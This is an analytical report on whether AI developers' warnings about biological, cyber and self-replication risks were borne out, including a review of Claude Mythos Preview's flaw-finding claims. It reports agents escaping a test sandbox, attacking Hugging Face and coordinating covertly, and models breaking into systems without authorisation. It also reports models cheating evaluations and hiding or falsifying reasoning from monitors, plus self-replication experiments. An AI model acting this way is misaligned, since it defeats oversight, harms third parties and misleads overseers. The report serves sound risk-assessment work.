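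Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told Axios in *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* that he expected "some of the successors" of o3, the company's reasoning model at the time, to reach the level, but he gave no date. He was concerned about "novice uplift", meaning that without safeguards a model would let people with no training in biology reproduce threats that experts already understood. He did not expect the models to invent new diseases. He said the safeguards would need to be nearly perfect, since even one failure in 100,000 was too many.

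OpenAI released the first such model a month later, on 17 July. It was ChatGPT agent, a version of the company's chatbot that could browse the web and operate a computer, and OpenAI treated it as High in biology and chemistry. The company said this was a precaution, and that it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. Because OpenAI both made the forecast and decided when to apply the label, the July decision shows only that its concern was consistent, not that the forecast was correct.

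Better evidence about novices comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026), a randomised trial run that same summer. It assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. Both groups attempted laboratory tasks that together represented much of the work of producing a virus. On the main measure, completion of the core sequence of tasks, 5.2 per cent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 6.6 per cent of the internet-only group. That is about four people against five, a difference that chance easily explains.

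Other results slightly favoured the AI group, which did better on four of the five tasks. In an analysis they added afterwards, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.74, which would mean that AI hindered people, to 2.6.

The trial is good evidence against an alarming reading of the warning, that any amateur with a chatbot could have done the laboratory work in mid-2025. But it cannot show that the warning was wrong. Heidecke was speaking of o3's successors, while the participants used models available that summer. So few people in either group completed the sequence that the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. It also tested typical novices, whereas the danger comes from the rare, unusually determined person who may spend far longer on the work.

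A lack of attacks would not show whether Heidecke was right either, because he was describing models without safeguards and OpenAI released its models with them. A year after the warning, OpenAI wrote in *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026) that AI's abilities in biology were improving rapidly and becoming more widely available. By then it had introduced GPT-Rosalind, a model built for biological research. Somebody would have to repeat the trial with models of that generation to find out whether Heidecke was right.

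### Google's alerts

In its safety policy, Google DeepMind defines capability thresholds, which it calls critical capability levels, and sets an alert below each one to give advance warning. The alert should go off early enough that no model crosses the threshold before the next round of tests.

Google reported by June 2025 that Gemini 2.5 Pro had triggered its alert for helping with cyberattacks, and said a revision might reach the threshold itself within the next few months. In August it reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a version that spends longer reasoning, had triggered the alert for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Each model was already on sale or went on sale the day of the report, so the warnings mainly concerned later models.

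Google released its next major model, Gemini 3 Pro, in November 2025 and reported that it had not reached any of the critical levels. By Google's own tests, the cyber forecast did not come true within the few months the company had mentioned. This is not a serious failing, because an alert is only useful if it can go off before a model reaches the critical level. Google published its reasons for the forecast in the technical documents that accompany its models, which few people outside the field are likely to read, and it had quietly begun preparing safeguards in case the forecast proved right.

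### Cyberattacks

OpenAI's warning of 10 December 2025 rested on firmer evidence. *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) gives scores for the company's models on capture-the-flag challenges, exercises in which a contestant breaks into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text. GPT-5 scored 27 per cent in August, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76 per cent in November. According to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025), scores rose partly because models could work alone for longer, which lets them keep trying until something succeeds.

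Reuters' *OpenAI Warns New Models Pose 'High' Cybersecurity Risk* (2025) reports that a model at the High level might produce working attacks on well-defended systems through previously unknown flaws, or help with complex intrusions into companies and industrial plants. The headline made the warning sound firmer than it was, since OpenAI had said it was planning as though each new model could reach that level.

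High scores on practice systems do not prove that a model can do this. The scores may also be misleading, because models sometimes cheat on tests. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its evaluations of cyber capability.

Within eight months, though, evidence came from real systems. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, in February 2026 and treated it as its first model at the High level in cybersecurity, again as a precaution. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped from their test and attacked Hugging Face. Franzen (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could ‘take over the entire Internet’* that they got out through a previously unknown flaw in the software that isolated them. The news prompted Anthropic to search its own records, and it disclosed in *Investigating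 three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during tests.

The December warning was about what the models would be able to do, and these intrusions demonstrated that ability outside a practice system. None was carried out by a criminal using a product, and OpenAI had reduced its agents' safeguards to find out how much they could do.

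OpenAI gave its next warning soon afterwards, in August, when it said it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, which it released as GPT-6 Astra. It concluded 25 days later that Astra did meet the threshold, the quickest confirmation of any warning so far. Once again, the company that gave the warning also confirmed it. AISI provided a partial outside check on 28 September, when it reported that Astra had carried out supply-chain attacks in simulations without being asked to, and had done so more often than earlier OpenAI models. Such attacks reach victims through software they depend on. Astra carried them out in 29.2 per cent of runs with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Next Web.

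The British result shows that Astra can complete a serious attack without human direction, at least against simulated targets. OpenAI's definition of Critical also requires success against many well-defended real systems, which the simulations could not test.

### A botnet that takes over the internet

Forecasts are a separate case because they can be wrong even when they are sincere and well argued. After the release of Mythos Preview, Amodei wrote that "biological risks may soon follow" the cyber risks and that serious risks from autonomous AI might not be far behind, but he gave no date.

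He was more precise in an essay on 12 September 2026 that called on the industry to slow down. He worried that in 6 to 12 months, between March and September 2027, a swarm of AI agents "could be capable of taking over the entire internet with a persistent botnet" (a network of hijacked devices under one controller). He thought the damage might reach hundreds of billions of dollars.

Amodei was extrapolating from the attack on Hugging Face. According to Franzen's account of METR's investigation, OpenAI had meant to isolate some 1,200 agents from one another, but they found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack. Some risked their own test scores to run experiments that might help the group. Researchers also found that agents identifying themselves as OpenAI systems had turned a neglected German programmers' wiki into a meeting place,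 leaving about 18,000 posts. These events show that agents can organise themselves against their developer's wishes, but they are much weaker evidence of how far such a group could spread.

Several security specialists interviewed for *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* (Sabin, 2026) doubted the forecast. Numa Dhamani of iVerify said the internet consists of so many different networks and technologies that taking over all of it would be nearly impossible, and asked what "take over" would mean in practice. Greg Notch of Expel called the idea "far-fetched" and complained that Amodei had not explained how to get from the concept to reality. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, called cost "a clear leash we've never had on a botnet". An ordinary botnet costs almost nothing to run because it uses its victims' devices, he said, while AI agents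 need a great deal of computing power that somebody must supply or pay for.

Others thought Amodei was right to worry, though not about the whole internet. Rahul Madduluri of Doppel told Sabin that persistent swarms could already cause many billions of dollars in damage by compromising a few widely used software suppliers. This makes Amodei's damage estimate easier to defend than his description of the event.

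### Models that copy themselves

A month later, Anthropic published *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026), which is relevant to Lee's objection. Zhou and Freeman asked whether a malicious model could run on the devices it hijacked, such as cheap television boxes and smart ovens. If it could, nobody would have to pay for its computing power, and defenders could not shut it off from one central point.

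The researchers tested separately whether models could get themselves running on such hardware and whether they could copy themselves from start to finish. A small model with nine billion parameters got a model running on eight of nine types of device. Models with up to 30 billion parameters could do many of the steps separately but made mistakes when combining them. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and stronger models completed the whole process. But the researchers had simplified the test and, according to The Korea Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* (2026), removed some of the security measures. The copies would also take days to double in number.

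Zhou and Freeman forecast that small models would match GLM-5.2 on these tests by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their past rate, and that small self-replicating models might be possible soon after. The Korea Times reported that small models could replicate autonomously by the end of the year. The original forecast is more modest. It is also easier to check, because Anthropic can run the same tests on new small models in January.

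Outside experts found the prospect of self-replicating models plausible but were less convinced by the details of Anthropic's test. Chris Canal, whose company EquiStamp evaluates models for AI developers and governments, told Engadget for *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?* that he would have expected to worry about such models in the summer of 2027. Michael Bailey, a botnet specialist at Georgia Tech, agreed that they were coming, but pointed out that the devices in Anthropic's artificial network had been trivially easy to break into. He also expected a real AI botnet to install a small program that takes instructions from elsewhere, rather than a full copy of the model, on every device. He thought AI would make botnets cheaper to build but wouldn't make them do anything new, so the usual defences of updates and good passwords would still apply.

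Other researchers have measured a similar trend. According to Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, the success rate of Anthropic's best models on a complete replication test rose from 6 to 81 per cent within 12 months, while the rate for OpenAI's best models rose from zero to 33 per cent. The experts Live Science consulted still thought it was too soon to panic.

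Even if the December forecast comes true, it will not confirm Amodei's, because a small model that copies itself slowly across badly protected television boxes falls far short of a swarm that controls the internet. But it would weaken Lee's argument that the cost of computing limits such a swarm.

### What employees told Axios

The insider report that Mills published on 24 November 2026 also concerns unreleased models, though it is not a capability warning. Its sources said that Anthropic and OpenAI had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believed these could be released safely. Some employees wanted to keep future frontier models inside the companies, while others wanted to stop training new ones.

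Their reasons were technical as well as moral. Developers train models partly by rewarding them for passing tests, and a more capable model is better at getting the reward by cheating, including by getting round its safeguards. Developers also monitor models for trouble by reading the reasoning they write out before acting. The sources told Mills that the most advanced models sometimes hid this reasoning or wrote a misleading version to satisfy their monitors. If so, the companies are losing one of their main ways to see what a model is doing.

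Part of this fits what the public already knows. Unreleased models had taken part in the attack on Hugging Face, and Mills cites their recent results in mathematics as a sign of their power. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic denied the report's main claims. OpenAI said new safety requirements might slow its releases, and Anthropic said it had delayed training a recent model to allow for more security. But the employees were anonymous, and the report did not name the models or describe the tests in enough detail for anyone to check them.

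According to Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed*, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, called such fears a distraction but added that "we have to shut the labs down" if their models proved unsafe. US Representative Greg Casar wanted the public to hear directly from the employees, IBTimes UK reported. Testimony under oath, along with the test records, could allow outsiders to judge the report.

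### The record so far

The table below compares each warning with what happened afterwards. A claim that a model "could" do something can never be proved wrong, so the verdicts are based on whether the ability appeared or the misuse took place. A warning can be marked "borne out" even if no disaster followed.

| Date | Claim | Stated time | Evidence offered | What followed | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
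| February 2019 | OpenAI: people could use GPT-2 to mass-produce fake news, spam and abuse | None | Writing samples and language tests | Full release in November 2019, with no strong evidence of misuse | Not borne out |
| March 2024 | OpenAI: imitation of voices carries serious risks | None, though it mentioned that year's elections | Demonstrations of Voice Engine | Impostors imitated public figures, apparently with other companies' tools | Borne out |
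| June 2025 | OpenAI: coming models will reach High in biology and could help novices | None, beyond "successors" of o3 | General trend in abilities | Precautionary High label in July; no clear benefit to novices in a trial of mid-2025 models | Cannot be judged |
| June 2025 | Google: a revised Gemini could reach the cyber threshold | Next few months | Gemini 2.5 Pro passed the alert level | Gemini 3 Pro below the threshold in November, by Google's tests | Not borne out |
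| August 2025 | Google: Gemini is nearing the threshold for weapons of mass destruction | None | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think passed the alert level | Gemini 3 Pro below the threshold in November, by Google's tests | Cannot be judged |
| December 2025 | OpenAI: coming models could reach High in cybersecurity | None | Test scores up from 27 to 76 per cent in three months | High label in February 2026; models broke into real systems by July | Borne out |
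| August 2026 | OpenAI: Astra may have reached Critical in cybersecurity | Present | OpenAI's own unfinished tests | OpenAI confirmed the level in September; AISI's simulations gave partial support | Borne out, mainly on OpenAI's word |
| September 2026 | Amodei: a swarm could be capable of taking over the internet | 6 to 12 months | The attack on Hugging Face | Security experts disagreed | Not yet due |
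| October 2026 | Zhou and Freeman: small models will match GLM-5.2 at copying themselves in simplified tests | End of 2026 | Experiments on a simplified network | Outside experts found the trend plausible | Not yet due |
| November 2026 | Employees: unreleased models are too dangerous to release | Present | Anonymous accounts from more than two dozen sources | Neither company denied the main claims; members of Congress called for oversight | Cannot be judged |

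## Was the warning about Claude Mythos Preview justified?

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, it made claims about how well the model found software flaws, how well it exploited them, and how soon others would have the same ability. Outsiders have since tested some of these claims. Anthropic was right that the model was far better than its predecessors at exploiting flaws. The model was also very good at finding them, but nobody has shown that it was much better at this than models already on sale. It is too early to judge the forecast of how soon others would match it.

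*Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence by the research organisation Epoch AI, distinguishes between the skills of finding and exploiting flaws. Finding a flaw means noticing a weakness in a program, and exploiting it means working out how to use that weakness to crash the program or take control of it. An attacker needs both skills, while a defender can often repair a flaw without knowing how to exploit it. A model that gets better only at exploiting therefore helps attackers more than defenders.

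### The claims of 7 April

Anthropic wrote that Mythos Preview had found thousands of high-severity flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Its examples included a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, which many programs use to handle video. Automated tests had run the faulty line in FFmpeg five million times without catching it. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026) called the examples "a barrage of hair-raising anecdotes". At least one was less alarming than its age suggests, since Anthropic's technical post of the same day, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), conceded that the FFmpeg flaw was not critical and would be hard to exploit.

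The larger claim in the technical post was about exploitation. Claude Opus 4.6, then the company's best public model, had almost never written a working exploit unaided. When the researchers gave it flaws it had found in the Firefox browser, it produced working exploits twice in several hundred attempts. When they repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it produced 181. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked it for an exploit in the evening and had one by the next morning. According to a footnote, the Firefox tests left out some of the defences that a real attacker would have to get past.

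Anthropic wrote only that "it will not be long" before these abilities spread. Six weeks later, Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) forecast that models at this level would become widely available within 6 to 12 months. On 2 June, the company's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) repeated the figure and added that other companies might release such models without safeguards. The forecast therefore puts wide availability between late 2026 and the middle of 2027.

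Anthropic said the consequences "could be severe" but did not predict a disaster. Carlini and colleagues expected defenders to benefit more than attackers after a difficult transition.

### Money, promises and hashes

Anthropic announced the model together with Project Glasswing, a programme that gave defenders restricted access to it. Eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, could use the model to look for flaws in their own systems, as could more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to organisations that support open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. It also promised to report within 90 days on what it had learned and what had been fixed.

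The donations were cash, but the credits paid for use of Anthropic's own model. Once the credits ran out, participants would pay $25 per million tokens (short pieces of text) of input and $125 per million of output. The credits were therefore partly an introductory offer, though they also let defenders start work at once.

Over 99 per cent of the flaws were still unpatched on the day of the announcement, and describing them would have helped attackers, so Anthropic published cryptographic hashes instead. A hash function turns a document of any length into a short string of characters. The same document always gives the same string, but changing even a comma gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to recover the document from the string, or to write a second document with the same string.

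Anthropic wrote up a flaw, ran the document through a hash function and published only the resulting string, or hash. It promised to publish the document within 135 days of reporting the flaw to the software's makers. Anyone can then run the document through the same function, and if the hashes match, Anthropic must have had exactly that document when it published the original hash.

A hash proves nothing about the contents of a document that nobody else has seen. Carlini and colleagues acknowledged that the files could have been empty. Even after a document is published, a matching hash does not show that the flaw was serious or that the model found it without help. The April post also contained only 15 hashes, too few to confirm a claim about thousands of flaws.

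Anthropic has since opened a public ledger, which held 7,349 hashes by 2 November. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains how to check an entry. The date beside each hash comes from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day the hash was published, so independent proof of the date would require an old copy of the ledger. Some documents are also late. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (2026), Anthropic was still holding back reports in November of serious flaws that had passed its disclosure deadline, and it gave the maintainers another 30 days.

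### Exploiting flaws

The British government's AI Security Institute tested the model independently in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Mythos Preview succeeded 73 per cent of the time on the institute's expert-level capture-the-flag challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. Such challenges test one skill at a time, so the institute also built a simulated company network. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which the institute estimates would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete them all, in three of its ten attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

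The simulated network was an easy target in some ways. Nobody was defending it, it lacked common security tools, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself once it had access to the network. The institute could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems.

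In these first tests, the model failed a second simulation, which involved industrial equipment, because it got stuck on the network's ordinary computers. Epoch AI notes that the version Anthropic gave to Glasswing partners later completed the simulation in three of ten attempts, and that no other model had completed it.

Epoch AI also built an index from about fifteen cybersecurity tests, most of which measure how well models write exploits. It then compared each model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months. The intervals overlap, so the size of Mythos Preview's lead over GPT-5.5 is uncertain. If the trend had continued, a model as good as Mythos Preview would have arrived around November 2026.

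Epoch AI explains why some sceptics had said that GPT-5.5 was just as good as Mythos Preview. Testers had sometimes used an early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5. Many of the tests were also too easy to show a difference between the two models, since both scored near the maximum.

Two harder tests appeared by late May. ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Bugcrowd, uses 41 old flaws in the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. To get the top score, a model has to make that part of the browser run any code the attacker chooses. Cheng and colleagues reported that Mythos Preview did this for 21 of the flaws and that no other model did it for any under the same conditions. ExploitGym, developed mainly by university researchers, gives a model two hours for each of 898 flaws. With some standard protections switched off, Mythos Preview exploited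 157 of them in the intended way, compared with 15 for Opus 4.6.

Anthropic had supported the development of both tests and ran its own models on them, which is a reason for some caution. But ExploitBench checked Anthropic's results, and the British tests support the same conclusion. The claim about exploitation is well supported, at least for targets that nobody is actively defending.

### Finding flaws

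No public test of how well models find flaws in source code was hard enough to rank the best ones, so Epoch AI counted the high- and critical-severity flaws recorded by 21 notable organisations. The count was 142 per cent above the 2025 baseline in April and 262 per cent above it in May. Organisations often record a flaw some time after finding it, so the final figures will probably be higher.

The rise began when Anthropic released the model to its partners, but the partners also began spending much more on the search for flaws at that time. They had up to $100 million of free credits, and OpenAI was paying for similar work through its Daybreak programme. A company that searches its software harder will find more flaws with almost any good tool. Separating the two causes would require giving an older model the same budget and the same programs to search. Anthropic's own researchers had evidence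 that older models would do well, as Carlini and colleagues wrote that Opus 4.6 had found serious flaws "almost everywhere we looked".

Anthropic reported in May that Mozilla had found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview. That was over ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. The difference is large enough to suggest that the model mattered, but it would be stronger evidence if Mozilla had put the same effort into both searches.

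The result was very different for curl, a widely used program for transferring data. Mythos Preview reported five findings, and the maintainers confirmed one as a low-severity security flaw. Epoch AI describes the other four as false positives, while Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, counts three false positives and one bug with no effect on security. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, saw "no evidence" that Mythos Preview was better at finding problems than the AI tools he had used before. Curl is among the most carefully checked programs in the world, so any new tool would find little there. The result is still informative because the older tools had apparently left almost nothing for Mythos Preview to find.

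Aisle reported that small models could recognise some of the same flaws. This supports the sceptics less than it first seems to, because Aisle gave the models the relevant pieces of code, while Mythos Preview started with whole programs and had to search them.

Carlini and colleagues describe how much searching this involved. The model first ranked a program's files by how likely they were to contain a flaw. Separate copies then examined different files, running the program to test for suspected flaws, and a final copy checked whether each reported flaw was real and important. A thousand runs on OpenBSD cost just under $20,000. The run that found the 27-year-old flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would find it. A small model that recognises a flaw in a short piece of code might miss it in a large program, or also flag hundreds of harmless lines.

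### How many of the findings were real?

Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute complained that Anthropic had not published false-positive rates, which show how often a tool reports flaws that do not exist. Without those rates, the number of flaws a tool finds is weak evidence that it is useful, because a tool that flagged every line of code would find every flaw and still be useless.

According to Anthropic's technical post, contractors reviewed 198 of the model's reports by hand and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89 per cent of cases. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos isn't a sentient super hacker, it's a sales pitch* objected that the claim of thousands of severe flaws rested on these 198 reviews. A sample of that size can be enough if it is typical of the rest, but this one may not have been, because Anthropic sent the most severe findings to the reviewers first.

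By 22 May reviewers, nearly all from independent security firms, had checked a much larger sample of 1,752 findings in open-source software that Mythos Preview had rated high or critical. Anthropic reported that 90.6 per cent were real flaws but that only 62.4 per cent deserved one of those two ratings. In September Garrity, who works for the security company VulnCheck, looked at findings that both Claude and the software's maintainers had rated. Claude had rated 91.5 per cent of them high or critical, while the maintainers had given those ratings to 51.3 per cent.

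So the model rarely invented flaws but often exaggerated how serious they were. This answers much of Khlaaf's complaint, though the evidence came only after the announcement had influenced people. The exaggeration also complicates Epoch AI's June conclusion that Mythos Preview's main advantages in finding flaws were probably fewer false positives and a better sense of which flaws were serious. Both findings could be true if earlier models exaggerated even more.

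Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) was harsher, calling Glasswing "a fantastic PR move" and saying it was "just not true" that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. The Firefox result makes this flat denial hard to accept, but Anthropic has not published the like-for-like comparison that would refute it.

### What Glasswing found and fixed

On 22 May, halfway through the promised 90 days, Anthropic reported that its roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in a month. Several told the company that they were finding bugs over ten times faster than before. The report gave totals and a few examples rather than full details, since most of the flaws had not yet been fixed. Schneier on Security objected that readers had to take the data on trust.

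Much larger figures followed in October. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, and that Anthropic's own search of open-source software had found another 5,500 by October. Over 33,000 of the total were of high or critical severity. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* (2026) adds that the partners' figures came from 33 organisations and that software makers had so far issued over 9,300 patches. Anthropic thinks the true number of flaws is at least five times higher. Outsiders can't check the partners' counts, because most of the flaws are in private code.

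They can check more of the work on open-source software, for which Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count. The table gives the figures for 2 November, which cover Mythos Preview and other Claude models.

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by the models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
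| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

The outside firms confirmed 94.2 per cent of the findings they reviewed. Anthropic counts a finding as confirmed even if it had already been reported or the maintainers do not intend to fix it, so the rate does not show how many findings were new and useful. More than half of the reports to maintainers, 3,225 in all, had not gone through outside review. Anthropic calls the number of patches a more reliable measure of impact.

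By that measure the results are modest, since maintainers had patched about one in eight of the flaws reported to them. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) found even fewer, counting 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's ledger. That was only 15 more than in September, although Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings since then. Garrity had pointed out in September that Anthropic's two counts of fixed flaws, then 421 and 202, didn't match.

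The backlog probably has two causes. Many open-source maintainers are volunteers, and in May some asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly because they could not keep up. Maintainers also put off flaws they consider minor, and they are unlikely to treat new reports as urgent if most earlier ones were rejected or minor. In October Anthropic introduced OSS Scanner, a free service that sends findings to maintainers without human review. By early November curl had received 45 reports from Anthropic, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). VulnCheck reports that of the 34 that curl had published, the maintainers had rejected 19, confirmed six as low severity and not yet assessed nine.

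Anthropic had said that models could find flaws faster than people could deal with them, and they did, so the slow repairs do not show that the April warning was wrong. But the delays weaken the idea that Glasswing would secure the most important software before others had similar models. In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced a $35 million fund for open-source security, nearly nine times the original donation.

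### Who got access

The restrictions on access partly failed on the first day. Hart (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos breach was humiliating*, cites a Bloomberg report that a small group of unauthorised users had had access to Mythos Preview since the day it was announced. This means that Anthropic had not secured a model it considered too risky for the public, and that its partners were not the only users, but it is not evidence about what the model could do.

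On 2 June Anthropic extended Glasswing to about 150 more organisations, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. It wrote that a general release would need very strong safeguards, and that it had not yet built them and knew of no other developer that had. One week later it released a model of the same class to the public.

The public model, Claude Fable 5, passed requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or copying AI models to the weaker Opus 4.8, and this happened in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions, according to LeoDex's *Anthropic launches Claude Mythos 5 for cybersecurity, Fable 5 for public*. Vetted users got Mythos 5, which was modestly better than Mythos Preview at cybersecurity. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) described selective access as a strategy that Anthropic and OpenAI were both adopting, which let them help decide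 which defenders got the best tools.

The two statements are compatible, though the timing looks bad for Anthropic. On 2 June the company had said that safeguards needed to be both strong and precise, because defenders and attackers often ask for the same things. Passing whole subjects to a weaker model can be a strong safeguard, but it is imprecise because it turns away honest security researchers along with criminals. Anthropic could therefore release Fable 5 without having solved the problem it described. Still, readers who had heard in April that the company had no plans for a general release of Mythos Preview could fairly conclude that the danger had been easier to manage than it sounded. The US government evidently still saw a danger, because it later issued an export control directive to suspend all access to both new models.

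The suspension did not last. On 6 October Anthropic merged Glasswing into a larger scheme, the Cyber Verification Program, which offers vetted users the company's strongest models with fewer safeguards. CNA reports that the lowest of its three tiers covers defensive work such as analysing malicious software, and that the middle one adds authorised practice attacks. The highest tier, which existing Glasswing members join, is for organisations that test systems such as power grids and flight controls. Anthropic and the US government vet these organisations together. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes a newer model that is also available only to vetted organisations, so the company still treats the unrestricted version as too dangerous for everyone else.

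### Why has there been no catastrophe?

No attacks on the scale that many people feared in April have followed. Sceptics take this as evidence that Anthropic exaggerated. No wave of attacks came after OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which scored close to Mythos Preview on several tests. By November, VulnCheck had linked 442 publicly catalogued flaws to Anthropic and knew of only two that attackers had used. Most of the flaws that Anthropic reported in open-source software are still unpatched, so patching cannot be the main reason that large attacks haven't happened.

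Anthropic's defenders can reply that the precautions worked. The company never offered the public an unrestricted model of this class, and Fable 5 passes dangerous requests to a weaker model. GPT-5.5 was a weaker comparison than it seemed, because it was much worse than the finished Mythos Preview at exploiting flaws. The low number of exploited flaws is also roughly what one would expect if Anthropic kept them secret until they were fixed, and attackers use only a small share of published flaws anyway.

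Some of the sceptics' evidence also supports the warning. Aisle's tests and the curl result suggest that cheap public models could already find serious flaws. If so, attackers already had enough flaws to work with and were more likely held back by a lack of skill at exploiting them, the skill in which Mythos Preview improved most. The break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models during tests, which came to light in July, also showed that AI models could get into real systems.

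On this evidence, Anthropic had good reason to warn people and give defenders a head start, but it encouraged people to be impressed by the thousands of flaws the model found. Many were less serious than the model had rated them, and older models could probably have found a good share. The rise from two working exploits to 181 was a better reason for concern. Whether the model would have led to disaster without the restrictions is unknown, and that may remain unknown until a model of similar strength is available without safeguards. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic increasingly sees different finders report the same flaws, which is one sign that such abilities are spreading.

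## How early should a warning come?

Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public so that defenders could repair important software before attackers had a comparable model. Whether defenders had enough time depended on how quickly people could write and install the repairs and how soon other developers caught up. A developer deciding when to warn knows neither for certain.

### The adaptation buffer

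In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between when a capability is first demonstrated at the frontier and when it becomes widely available. During that time, people know what attackers will soon be able to do with AI and can prepare. Toner would start the buffer even earlier if developers can clearly forecast the capability.

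The buffer ends because matching an existing model gets cheaper. Training the best model costs more each year, but once somebody has reached a given level of performance, the cost of reaching it again falls quickly. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2. Training it in 2020 took at least $4.6 million in computing by one estimate, and two years later another company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. A government can monitor the few companies at the frontier, but it has much less hope of controlling a fixed ability, such as helping a novice attack a power grid, because more people can afford to build a model with that ability every year.

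Toner was arguing against proposals to keep dangerous models from terrorists indefinitely, as governments have tried to do with nuclear weapons. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* points out that nuclear controls took decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, and were enforceable only because a bomb needs enriched uranium. Toner thinks AI is more like nuclear weapons would be if the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking. Inspectors would eventually have to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

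She is just as critical of those who show only that control would be oppressive and wouldn't work. Showing this doesn't stop the attacks, so society still needs another way to prevent or survive them.

### Preparing for a capability that will spread

Bernardi and colleagues describe the alternative, adaptation, in more detail. Adaptation reduces the harm from a capability that people already have, whereas safeguards and restricted access change what AI can do or who can use it. Flood defences similarly reduce the harm from a warming climate without cutting emissions. To counter criminals who use AI to write convincing emails to a company's staff, they suggest that the company could make staff contact details harder to find, train staff to recognise the emails and let very few people open the most sensitive files. Against attacks on infrastructure, they recommend backup power for hospitals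 and rehearsals for restarting the electricity grid.

Bernardi and colleagues want adaptation to complement safeguards. Safeguards fail because some developers release models without any, users can cheaply strip them from open-weight models, and models leak. Meta's Llama leaked online a week after the company began offering it to researchers on request.

Early information gives people more time and helps them prepare for the right thing. DARPA and ARPA-H, two US government research agencies, funded work on hardening infrastructure before AI tools for finding flaws had spread. But knowing about a danger is often not enough to prompt action. Governments took decades to act against smoking after its effects were widely understood.

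In *Beyond Glasswing* (June 2026), Ee and Kraprayoon worry that defenders will waste the time that restricted access has given them. They compare this risk with China's Covid lockdowns, which kept the disease out for two years while too few vulnerable old people got vaccinated, so that many died when the restrictions ended. They worry most about hospitals, utilities and port authorities, which lack the staff to use a powerful model even if somebody gives them one. They want governments to turn models into tools that these organisations can run, as ARPA-H is doing for hospitals with a programme of more than $40 million.

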